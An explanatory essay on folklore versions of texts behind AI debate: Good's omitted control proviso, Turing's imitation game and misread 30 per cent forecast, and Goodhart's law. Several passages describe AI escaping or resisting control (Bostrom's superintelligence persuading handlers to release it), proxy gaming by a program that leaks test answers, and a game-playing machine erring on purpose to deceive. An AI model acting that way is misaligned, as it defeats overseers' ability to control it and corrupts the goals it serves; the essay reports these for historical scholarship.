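# Folklore versions of founding texts in AI and AI risk

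## What is a folklore version of a text, and how can one be recognised?

Debate about artificial intelligence draws on a few older texts. People cite Alan Turing on whether machines can think, Isaac Asimov on laws for robots, Charles Goodhart on what happens to a measure once it becomes a target, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on a machine that makes paperclips. Many who cite these ideas learned them from a lecture, a newspaper or a footnote and never read the original. Their versions often differ slightly from what the author wrote, and occasionally differ greatly.

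The *source text* of an idea is the publication, talk or message in which someone first set it out. A *folklore version* is a widely repeated form of the idea that people credit to the source text, although the text does not support some part of it. A writer who changes an old idea and presents the result as their own has not created a folklore version, because they have not misreported anybody. Folklore versions can spread along a *citation chain*, a series of authors who each take a claim from an earlier citer instead of the source text. Conditions and limits are easily lost along the way, and one that the original author stated but later versions omit is a *lost qualifier*. Some folklore versions are false, some are harmless and some improve on the original.

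Several AI terms recur in the disputed texts. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Suppose a company wants a tutoring program to help pupils understand algebra. Understanding is hard to measure, so the company trains the program by rewarding it for raising test marks. The marks are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the actual goal. If the program learns to leak the answers, it raises marks without improving understanding. This is an *outer alignment failure*, because the fault lies in the objective the company chose. Now suppose the company finds a faultless objective, but the pupils who learn most during training also happen to spend the longest at the screen. The program may learn the goal of keeping pupils at the screen. That would be an *inner alignment failure*, because the program's goal would differ from the objective it was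 trained on.

A *superintelligence* is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom pointed out in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that the chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was clever at only one thing. A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom calls this a "top goal" in that paper.

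### Four kinds of change and three questions

A folklore version may change the wording or authorship of an idea, as when a later writer tidies a sentence or a more famous person gets the credit. It may drop a qualifier but keep the rest of the sentence. It may also keep every word but change the text's function, as when readers treat Asimov's stories as an engineering design or one of Turing's forecasts as a pass mark. The last kind reports an event or a number for which nobody can produce an adequate record, so it is awkward to check because there is no good text to compare it with. One passage can belong to several of these kinds at once.

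Three questions sort the cases.

1. What did the author write?
2. Where does the popular form first appear?
3. Does any argument depend on the difference?

To find out what the original text claims, a reader needs the surrounding pages as well as the famous sentence, since a condition may be stated a paragraph away. Sometimes the altered version started with the original author. To test whether the change matters, a reader can put the original wording back into the later argument and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the change is harmless in that argument, however inaccurate the quotation, though the same cut can be serious in another paper.

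### The last invention

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Most of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is about the brain, memory and the meaning of words, but it is famous for one paragraph near the start. There, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. He argues that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

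Without the proviso, the conclusion about what people need doesn't follow from the earlier steps, which are about what the machine could do. It also has to be true that people can use the machine's abilities. If the machine designs ever better machines but ignores its makers, people will still have many unmet needs, the first being a way to stop it.

The next page suggests that Good meant the clause as more than a joke, although the paper contains several. There he valued the machine at perhaps a "megakeynes", a million times the sum another writer had put on the economist John Maynard Keynes, and remarked that "the sign is uncertain". He also raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant. The worry was older than the paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes a 1959 report in which Good already described machines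 designing better machines and an "explosion". He wrote that the result would be either a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

So the idea predates the 1965 paper. A parenthesis right after the paper's sentence about the explosion cites three of Good's earlier pieces, including the 1959 report. Quotations of the passage routinely omit this clue that the idea had a history.

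Restoring only the proviso would distort Good's view in a different way, by making him look like a prophet of doom. He wanted an ultraintelligent machine built, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on its *early* construction.

The form without the proviso first appears in Good's own conclusions. He judged it more probable than not that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century and would be "the last invention that man need make", because it would lead to an intelligence explosion. He attached no condition this time, perhaps because he thought that stating it once was enough. A writer who reports only the prediction can therefore cite the paper's last section. But the paper does not support ending the earlier quotation with a full stop after "need ever make", where Good put a comma and a condition.

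That full stop is now common. It ends the quotation in David Donoho's *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) and on the quotation site organism.earth, in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Donoho's paper introduces the passage as something the futurist Ray Kurzweil calls attention to, so the words may well have come through Kurzweil. An ellipsis is more honest, since it shows that something is missing. It is harder to settle who first made the cut. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat already complained that people almost always leave out both the proviso and the paper's opening sentence. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, had seen the paper cited only for this one paragraph, which he quoted with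 its proviso.

"Almost always" is too strong if it means that nobody gets it right, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) prints the sentence with its proviso, in a passage that the reading site Bookmate reproduces. Barrat's gloss is also questionable. He took the clause to mean that people will not know how to control the machine, so that the machine "will have to tell us itself". Good made the last-invention claim conditional on the machine's help, but he did not say that people could never work out the method on their own.

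Despite Barrat's complaint, his own book became a source for the shortened passage. He first printed Good's words in the usual shortened form, ending in dots, and gave the missing half a few paragraphs later. A class page at Roanoke College copied the shortened form, citing his book, and listed the point about control as a quotation from Barrat. A student who relies on that page would see Good's claim without its condition and think the condition was Barrat's idea.

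A smaller case on the same page of Good's paper shows how several changes can accumulate. Good reported that B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good told the story to show that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He replied that a machine of merely ordinary ability would indeed be uneconomical, but that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) repeats Good's paraphrase word for word but puts it in quotation marks as Bowden's own speech. It omits Good's reply and presents the remark as "perhaps the best argument" against anyone ever producing such a machine, although Good had used it as an example of a mistake. Just above, it quotes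 Good's last-invention sentence but replaces the proviso with an ellipsis.

### When the missing clause matters

Bostrom wrote in a 2003 paper that superintelligence "may be the last invention humans ever need to make". The line leaves out Good's condition, and Good is not in the references. By the definition above, this is not a folklore version, because Bostrom credited the line to nobody. Omitting Good is a matter of credit, which leaves open whether the missing condition damages the argument.

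The rest of Bostrom's paper could stand unchanged if Good's proviso were restored to the early line. That line supports the claim that progress in every other technology accelerates once a superintelligence does the research. Much of the paper then deals with control. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might thwart any attempt to interfere with it, or talk its handlers into releasing it from an isolated computer. Its designers must therefore give it a friendly top goal at the outset (the paper's paperclip machine illustrates what a mistake there could lead to), and a machine that starts out friendly will have no reason to rid itself of its friendliness. If anything, Bostrom's condition is stricter than Good's. Good hoped for a machine docile enough to explain how to control it, whereas Bostrom wanted the problem of control solved before anyone switched the machine on.

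The same goes for the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that exists largely because of worries about controlling superintelligence. Even this FAQ ends Good's sentence at "ever make". The incomplete quotation doesn't weaken the FAQ's argument, because the page then explains at length why bad motivations would be dangerous and why neither confinement nor built-in rules would be likely to help.

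Economists supply a case where something does go missing. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, cited Good when they asked whether AI could make growth explode. In one of their examples the machine improves itself. Write A for its productivity at cognitive tasks and suppose that A grows according to

dA/dt = A^(1+ω).

If ω is greater than zero, each gain speeds up the next so strongly that A passes every finite value before the date 1/(ωA₀^ω), where A₀ is the starting level. With A₀ = 1 and ω = 1/2, that date is two units of time away. A second equation feeds this intelligence into physical production:

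dB/dt = A^γ F(K, L),

where B is productivity at physical tasks, F depends on capital K and labour L, and γ is positive. When A explodes, B explodes too, and the output of the economy can follow.

The proviso belongs in the second equation, which assumes that the machine applies its intelligence to human production. No amount of intelligence guarantees that. Aghion and colleagues listed four objections to their own scenarios: some essential task may resist automation, new ideas may become harder to find, physical law may limit a process the economy needs, and very fast innovation may destroy the reward for human research. They did not list the question of whether people could control the machine. Good's proviso would have made a fifth objection, and a more basic one, since the others limit how much the machine can produce and this one concerns whether it produces anything for people at all.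 The mathematics still holds for a machine that cooperates, but a reader who wants to know whether explosive growth would make people rich needs the missing condition.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is harder to classify. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, used the shortened passage, including its full stop, as the epigraph to his chapter on the intelligence explosion. He argues in that chapter that superintelligence would probably bring "a decisive military advantage", and Trent Kannegieter (2024), summarising the manuscript for the legal site Lawfare, describes it as treating the survival of the free world as being at stake. But a country gains from building superintelligence first only if it can direct what it has built, so the strategic case depends on the clause missing from the epigraph. Aschenbrenner does supply that premise elsewhere. He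 writes of superintelligence's "peril" as well as its power, and the chapter list in Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024) includes "Superalignment", his former team's name for the problem of getting AI much smarter than people to follow human intent. The epigraph still makes Good appear to vouch for the machine without conditions.

### Distortion and development

When an idea changes as people use it, the change is not necessarily an error. lukeprog observed that early ideas about AI risk "grew and mutated" as they passed from mind to mind, and Good himself revised his ideas considerably. In 1959 he wanted machines whose aim was to serve people, and in 1965 he wanted them to be docile. By 1970 he was arguing that control of the power switch would not be enough, because the machine could recommend who should operate it and later replace those operators with robots, so people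 would have to monitor its "motivation". In 1982 he suggested that one might build the machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems involved in making a machine ethical, which is hard to reconcile with his 1970 argument unless the machine is already trustworthy. His longtime assistant Leslie Pendleton told Barrat that Good eventually changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. A source text records only what its author wrote on one occasion, so the 1965 paper should not be treated as Good's lifelong view.

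Other people may revise the idea too. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz, whom lukeprog also quotes, reused Good's opening sentence about human survival, but softened "depends" to "may depend" and added that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant. His sentence is more careful than Good's, and perhaps better, and he presented it as his own. Bostrom did much the same in 2003 when he asked for a friendly goal instead of docility. A development like this carries its author's name, and readers can judge it on its merits.

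A distortion attributes a new claim to the original author. Aghion and colleagues associated Good's intelligence explosion with "infinite intelligence in finite time", but Good described only machines that leave human intelligence far behind. If they had written that one can *model* his explosion as a path to infinity, as their equations do, this would have been a respectable development of his idea.

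## What did Turing propose, and what is the test that now bears his name?

Many people would describe the Turing test in a way that Alan Turing never did, although nearly every part of their description comes from something he wrote or broadcast. In this version, a judge chats by keyboard with a hidden partner for five minutes. If the partner is a computer and at least 30 per cent of judges take it for a person, it passes, which is supposed to prove that it can think. The 30 per cent figure comes from a forecast Turing made.

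### The game in the 1950 paper

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and set it aside within a paragraph. Answering it required definitions of "machine" and "think". If he took those from ordinary usage, the answer would depend on something like an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He therefore replaced the question with one about what he called the *imitation game*.

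In the game, a man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of a questioner (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the man. They type their answers so that the questioner can't recognize them by voice. The man tries to mislead the questioner, and the woman tries to help. She can type that she is the woman, but this doesn't help much because the man can type the same.

Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Would the questioner "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman play? He liked this question because it separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, so the machine's appearance doesn't count against it. The questioner may raise almost any subject. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34,957 to 70,764 and, after about thirty seconds, answers 105,621, which is a hundred too low. Turing did not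 point out the error, but it is probably deliberate. Later in the paper he explained that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose so that its accuracy didn't give it away.

He next limited "machine" to digital computers and explained that one such computer, given enough storage and speed, can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. This let him restate his question as whether a single computer, suitably enlarged and programmed, could satisfactorily play the part of A, with a man rather than a woman as B. Turing did not comment on the change from a woman to a man, and scholars still disagree about what it means.

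Nearly half the paper consists of replies to objections, and the game changes again in these replies. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered by imagining an examiner who questions the machine about its sonnet. He noted that oral examiners already use this form of the game, without player B, to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Elsewhere he proposed putting the players in a telepathy-proof room, since he thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming.

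The last part of the paper discusses how to build a machine that could play the imitation game. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". (That is about 10^9 digits if they work every day of the year.) He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educating it. Programmers would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again, with the experimenter's judgement taking the place of natural selection. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments less likely. These signals carry very little information, however, so he thought the teacher would also need a language for giving orders. He warned that the teacher would often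 be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the pupil.

Turing also produced a folklore version in this part of the paper and then corrected it. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing quoted her accurately, but four pages later he reported her as saying that a machine can *only* do what we tell it to do. Five pages after that, he put the popular form in quotation marks and noted in a footnote that Lovelace's statement "does not contain the word 'only'".

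### Where the 30 per cent comes from

Before answering the objections, Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the game well. He expected that after five minutes of questions, an average questioner would have at most a 70 per cent chance of telling the players apart correctly. He measured capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, which is its capacity in bits. His figure is therefore about 125 megabytes, roughly 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer he was using.

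If the questioner is right at most 70 per cent of the time, the machine fools the questioner at least 30 per cent of the time. Turing was predicting how far programmers would get by about the year 2000, and he did not say that a machine which got that far would have passed a test.

His opening question implies a different standard, under which the machine has to fool questioners as often as a man does when he pretends to be a woman. A machine that fools them 30 per cent of the time has done badly if men succeed half the time, but has beaten the men if they succeed one time in five. Nobody can know how often men succeed without running the game with people. A questioner who tossed a coin would be right 50 per cent of the time, so questioners who are right 70 per cent of the time are still detecting the machine better than chance.

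Turing did want someone to run the games and count the results. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his belief would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". This passage seems to support the popular view, but the count would show whether his prediction was right, and the prediction could come true without settling whether the machine thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* draws the same distinction. The percentage and the five minutes are fixed in the prediction, but anyone may adjust them in the test itself.

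Even writers who quote the forecast accurately can make the mistake. Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, quote it word for word and complain that people neglect its details. In the next sentence they restate it as saying that a computer "should 'win'" with a likelihood of 70:30, and they call the figures "requirements". Turing gave the 70 to the questioner, and he was making a prediction rather than setting a requirement.

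### Turing's other versions

Turing had described a simpler game two years earlier in *Intelligent Machinery* (Turing, 1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In the game, someone plays chess against both a human opponent and a "paper machine", a person who follows written rules exactly as a computer would. Turing said he had tried something like it and that the player might find it quite hard to tell the two apart.

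Turing's last recorded version of the test comes from *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC discussion with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In this version, a jury replaces the single questioner. Each jury judges many times, and sometimes it is dealing with a man rather than a machine.

| Version | Who judges | Who else plays | What the machine has to do |
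|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 report | A chess player | Another chess player | Play chess like a person |
| 1950, opening | One questioner | A woman | Take the man's part |
| 1950, restated | One questioner | A man | Give the answers a man would give |
| 1950, oral examination | One examiner | Nobody | Show that it understands its own sonnet |
| 1952 broadcast | A jury | On some occasions, a man in the machine's place | Pretend to be a man, convincingly |

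These variations show that a Turing test doesn't need three players, although people sometimes insist that it does and that a chat with one hidden partner doesn't count. The opening game has three, but Turing dropped one of them himself in 1950, and in 1952 he had the jury face a man on some occasions and a machine on others. He also wrote "our test" three times in the 1950 paper, contrary to the popular claim that he only spoke of a "game" and that commentators turned it into a "test".

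Even careful reference works simplify Turing's proposal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described a game in which the questioner must say which player is the person and which is the machine. Turing never put it quite that way, though this is a fair reconstruction of what he was after by the middle of the paper. The omission of I. J. Good's proviso is far more serious. Still, a reader who knows only the encyclopedia's summary will be puzzled to hear that the game began with a man pretending to be a woman.

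The broadcast is the best evidence of what Turing meant by passing. He said that the machine would pass only if the pretence was "reasonably convincing", and that it had to fool a considerable proportion of the jury, but he gave no percentage. When Newman asked about a contest with no questions barred, Turing answered that a machine would need "at least 100 years" to stand any chance. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, uses this reply against the belief that he expected a machine to pass by about 2000. It is easier to suppose that he was talking about two different achievements, a respectable showing over five minutes and success against any questions at all, than that 30 per cent had always been his pass mark and he doubled his estimate without mentioning it. Still, he may have grown more cautious in two years.

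### Machines taking control

In 1951 Turing gave two radio talks that are now cited in arguments about AI risk. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) observed that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should "as a species, feel greatly humbled". In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) went further, saying that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". He said people should expect to lose control to the machines at some stage, and credited the idea to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

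The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes both talks as early warnings in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI under human control. The talks are good evidence that Turing raised the possibility, but poor evidence that he thought it was close. In the first talk, he said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

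In *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2018), Proudfoot argues that Turing was satirising people who panicked about electronic brains, so quoting him as a prophet misses the joke. Her evidence is that he referred to *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel, and also said that pigs or rats might supersede us. But her account needs correcting too, because she reports that Turing called the prospect "remote" and leaves out the rest of the sentence, which mentions anxiety. She also treats the reference to *Erewhon* as a sign that the pig and the rat are ironic, although he mentioned the novel and the animals in different talks. And Turing used the animals to make a serious contrast. He said people have stopped worrying about pigs and rats because those animals have lived alongside us for so long without getting much cleverer, whereas "this new danger is much closer".

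Turing was certainly enjoying himself, but he may also have meant what he said. His 1950 paper suggests that he did not consider the fear of thinking machines foolish in itself. In it, he considered the objection that the consequences of machines thinking would be "too dreadful", so we should hope that they cannot. He replied that this argument was not substantial enough to need refuting and that consolation would be more appropriate. His reply rejects the fear as an argument that machines cannot think, but leaves open whether the consequences would be dreadful.

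### What success would show

Scholars disagree about what Turing thought a winning machine would have demonstrated. Jack Copeland, a philosopher who introduced Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, quotes three writers who thought Turing was offering a behavioural or "operational" definition that equates thinking with the ability to win the game. One of them is Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges. The foreword to Epstein (2008), *Parsing the Turing Test*, comes close to this reading when it describes a "simple operational test" designed to stop the conversation.

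The easiest reading to refute is that Turing defined thinking as winning the game. He called the game a "criterion", and he admitted that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a man does. Such a machine would think but lose the game, which would be impossible if thinking were defined as winning. In 1952 he said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking".

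Copeland thinks winning the game is *sufficient* for thinking but not necessary, much as breathing unaided is sufficient for being alive. This reading fits the 1950 text better, and it also weakens a famous objection. In 1956 the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined a machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation and merely looks up the right one. It would win the game without thinking. The example refutes a definition, which has to hold in every imaginable case, but it is much weaker against a claim about machines that somebody could actually build. Turing was forecasting a machine with 10^9 bits of storage, a figure hardly anyone quotes. That machine could not hold the table, because there are more than 10^715 strings of 500 characters in an alphabet of 27 symbols.

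Turing may not even have wanted to claim that passing the test is enough to show that a machine thinks. In the broadcast, he said that one might call his proposal a test of whether a machine thinks, but that it would be better "to avoid begging the question" and call the machines that pass "Grade A". He said that asking whether machines could pass was not the same as asking whether they think, but was near enough for the purpose.

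Some commentators hold that the machine must do what the man did and pass for a woman. The opening of the paper supports them, since the machine takes the man's part "in this game". Most of the other evidence is against this reading. Turing later gave B's part to a man, he assumed that the machine's best strategy was to answer as a man naturally would, and in 1952 he had the machine pretend to be a man. Copeland concludes that Turing is rather unlikely to have intended a test of impersonating women. In Copeland's reading, the original game still supplies the score that the machine has to match.

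Proudfoot starts from Turing's 1948 report, whose last section is titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept". There Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. She infers that he took intelligence to be what philosophers call a response-dependent concept. Colour is another example on some theories, because a thing's colour depends on how it looks to normal people in normal light. Likewise, on her reading, a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average questioner in an unrestricted game played in the actual world. This reading explains why Turing cared about the questioner's mistakes and wanted that person to be average. But it has a gap, because the questioner has to say which player is human, and might well recognise the machine as a machine because it seems brilliant.

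Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, reads the game as a thought experiment. By his count, Turing spent little more than three pages on the proposal, six on computers and over eighteen on objections and learning machines. He argues that the game keeps changing because Turing was adapting it to his critics. Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi had dismissed chess and demanded mastery of language, so Turing based the game on conversation. Turing's question about whether "imaginable" computers would do well also fits this reading, though his remark about doing the experiment at the end of the century fits it less well.

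In a 1995 conference paper, *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford complained that Turing's several versions of the test amounted to poor experimental design. They also found the emphasis on human conversation biased towards our own species, and circular, because nobody could define conversational competence except as passing the test. Gonçalves grants that their analysis is "compelling" if one treats the test as a practical experiment, but calls it anachronistic to do so. That objection is too quick, because Turing himself discussed using a number of questioners and compiling statistics. Even if Hayes and Ford had misjudged his purpose, they were right about the experiment, which other people were by then running every year in his name.

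### From ELIZA to GPT-4.5

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that picked out key words in what a user typed and turned the user's sentences back as questions, as a psychotherapist might. Some users were hard to convince that it was not human, and Weizenbaum called this "a striking form of Turing's test". Gonçalves argues that Weizenbaum changed the test from Turing's question of whether a machine could learn enough to imitate human intelligence to the question of how little machinery it takes to fool people. On this account, most of the familiar complaints about the Turing test are about Weizenbaum's version of it.

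In Turing's game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, the questioner knows that one of the players is a machine and is trying to identify it. ELIZA's users were not trying to expose it as a machine, and they had no human player to compare it with. Weizenbaum also left out the learning that Turing discussed in the last part of his paper.

But the change of meaning began before ELIZA. Ten years earlier, Shannon and McCarthy were already describing Turing's proposal as a definition on which a machine thinks if it can "deceive a human questioner for a reasonable period of time". Gonçalves also claims that a machine qualifies for Turing's test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass, but Turing's own words contradict this. His 1950 forecast is about what people will be able to "programme" computers to do in the game. He describes the machine that makes deliberate errors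 in arithmetic as "programmed for playing the game", and in 1952 he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks". Gonçalves relies on a 1951 remark about "a gross form of cheating", which he credits to *Can Digital Computers Think?* The remark actually comes from another talk, *A Heretical Theory*, where Turing applied it to arranging a machine's education so that the machine automatically built a structure the teacher had planned in advance. He was asking whether such a machine had really learned anything, not excluding programmed machines from the game.

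Regular contests began in 1991, when the entrepreneur Hugh Loebner sponsored an annual prize for chatbots. A program called PC Therapist won the first three contests and fooled half the judges in the first, when each program could keep to a single topic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entrants over the prize's first decade came nowhere near what Turing had forecast, since fairly blunt questions exposed all of them. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize". By the time Hayes and Ford wrote, the contests were therefore rewarding programs for evasiveness, roughly as one would expect if researchers made winning an imitation contest their goal.

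The best-known claim that a program had passed the Turing test came in 2014, when newspapers reported the success of Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy. It had fooled 33 per cent of the judges at a competition, which counts as passing only if Turing's forecast of 30 per cent is treated as a pass mark. Proudfoot denies in IEEE Spectrum that the program passed, but she accepts that the disguise was within the rules, since the tricks Turing allowed would include pretending to be a foreigner with a shaky grasp of the language. Even if 30 per cent is the pass mark, the small number of judges makes the result uncertain. If ten judges out of thirty are wrong, for instance, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19 to 51 per cent.

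Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a much better experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They used three players, as Turing proposed in 1950. Each participant held two five-minute typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then said which was the person. The researchers planned the analysis in advance and repeated the test on two separate groups of people. When they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. The figure was 56 per cent for Meta's LLaMa-3.1 with the same instruction, 21 per cent for GPT-4o without the persona, and 23 per cent for ELIZA.

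Participants who faced GPT-4.5 identified the human correctly only 27 per cent of the time, far below the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast. He was about twenty-five years out on the date and further out on storage, since LLaMa-3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which at sixteen bits each take up several thousand times the capacity he predicted. ELIZA, a keyword program from 1966, came within seven percentage points of the supposed 30 per cent pass mark, which is a good reason not to treat reaching that mark as proof of thought.

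The other implications depend on how Turing is read. If he was defining thought, GPT-4.5 thinks when given a persona and GPT-4o without one does not, which is a strange thing for a definition to imply. If winning is sufficient for thinking but not necessary, GPT-4o's failure doesn't show whether it thinks, and GPT-4.5's success is evidence that it does, provided that five minutes with ordinary questioners is a severe enough trial. Turing's estimate of a hundred years was for a machine facing any questions at all, and a longer contest with determined questioners would be closer to that. Goostman's result is too weak to support much on either reading. The experiment has no bearing on the gender test, because nobody was pretending to be a woman. It fits Proudfoot's reading fairly well, since the judges were ordinary people giving their honest reactions, although they reported who seemed human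 rather than who seemed intelligent.

Gonçalves thinks that no single contest could settle a thought experiment. He cares more that machines have mastered language by learning, which Turing's critics had thought impossible. This is a fair claim on Turing's behalf, but Gonçalves also says that Turing conjectured in 1950 the "critical-scale phenomena" of today's systems, which improve markedly once their data and computing power pass certain thresholds. The passage he cites compares a mind to an atomic pile. Turing wrote that most minds are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea put into them produces less than one idea in reply, and he asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical", so that one idea would set off many more. He mentioned no threshold of data or computing power, and he described the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

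## What did Goodhart say, and who wrote the sentence quoted as his law?

The sentence "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" usually goes by the name of Goodhart's law, but the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it, in a 1997 article about British universities. She took the idea from Keith Hoskin. Charles Goodhart wrote his own sentence in 1975, when he was an economist at the Bank of England, in response to a problem with controlling the money supply.

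### Money targets that stopped working

A central bank that wants to control inflation cannot set prices itself, but it has some influence over how much money there is. If money has moved in step with people's incomes for years, and incomes with prices, then slowing the growth of money ought to slow inflation. Hartmann, Huang and Schoenmaker (2018) recount in *The Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* that Goodhart and a colleague studied part of this chain in 1970, asking whether changes in money came before changes in output and prices. At first the relationship looked quite stable.

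Economists can measure money in several ways, depending on which kinds of bank deposit they add to cash. Goodhart's encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, describes how more and more central banks adopted a target for money in the early 1970s. Each chose the measure that had tracked incomes most steadily up to then. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and incomes had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target.

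Banks and their customers can cause this without breaking any rule. Suppose customers keep £100 billion in the accounts that a target covers, and the central bank makes it costly for banks to offer those accounts. The banks invent a new account that the target doesn't cover, and customers move £10 billion into it. The official count has fallen by a tenth, but customers can spend as much as before, so there is no reason for inflation to fall. The Cambridge mathematician Michael McIntyre quotes this explanation on a web page about the law (McIntyre, 2000). It comes from a popular reference book of 1990, which says that financial institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets".

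Luck may also explain part of the pattern. If a country compares several counts and keeps the one with the best record, some of that record is probably luck that won't last. The chosen count would then deteriorate more than the others even if nobody had put pressure on it, but luck alone would not make it worse than the rejected counts. Goodhart does not say whether the chosen count became worse than the others or only deteriorated more.

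### What the 1975 sentence claims

Goodhart made his remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. He said the breakdowns accorded with "Goodhart's Law", which by his own account he named after himself. The law was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

A statistical regularity is a relationship between two things, in this case money and incomes, but the popular sentence refers only to a measure. A measure can stay accurate after the relationship breaks down. A central bank might count deposits to the penny and hit its target exactly, and Goodhart's law could still apply, because the deposit figure might no longer help anyone predict inflation.

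A reader can get from Goodhart's sentence to the popular one only by taking "good measure" to mean a good guide to something else. That is a fair reading for a proxy, since people use one only because it is supposed to correlate with what they care about. For the tutoring program that learns to leak answers, Goodhart's version would be that the link between marks and understanding tends to collapse once the company trains the program to raise marks, and the popular version means nearly the same thing.

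The popular sentence differs slightly from Goodhart's because it drops his qualifier, "tend to". The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether a proxy *must* fail, a question that mathematicians have since studied directly. Goodhart also made the collapse depend on an attempt at control. McIntyre compares the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, arguing that measuring a system usually disturbs it, but this comparison leaves out the attempt at control. Central banks could choose a count with a good record only because people had already been measuring it for years, apparently without harm.

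### A throwaway line

The encyclopedia entry circulates as an unsigned blog post, but Goodhart clearly wrote it. The post describes in the first person what he said in Sydney, and the London School of Economics lists the published version as Goodhart (2025), *Goodhart's law*, in the second edition of the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking*. The blog's text probably comes from the first edition (2015).

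In it Goodhart calls his sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on "limited empirical observation" and had no deeper analysis behind it. He had never expected people to use it regularly, let alone seriously. He gave much the same account in an interview quoted in *Big data*, a blog post from the think tank Radix UK, saying he was "better known for a throwaway line in a speech" than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. He was recalling the remark decades later and may have made it sound more casual than it was. But he named the law after himself in front of other economists, which suggests he was probably joking.

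Someone who cites the 1975 paper to show that a proxy is bound to fail is relying on a joke about a few years of monetary data. The claim may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas supplied the missing theory for economic policy. His argument, now called the Lucas critique, is that people base their decisions partly on what the government does, so a relationship observed under one policy may not hold under another. Suppose shoppers have always spent more after a surprise tax cut. If the government starts cutting taxes every December, they will put off their shopping until then. To predict this, an economist needs a model of what shoppers want and know, which past sales figures alone can't provide.

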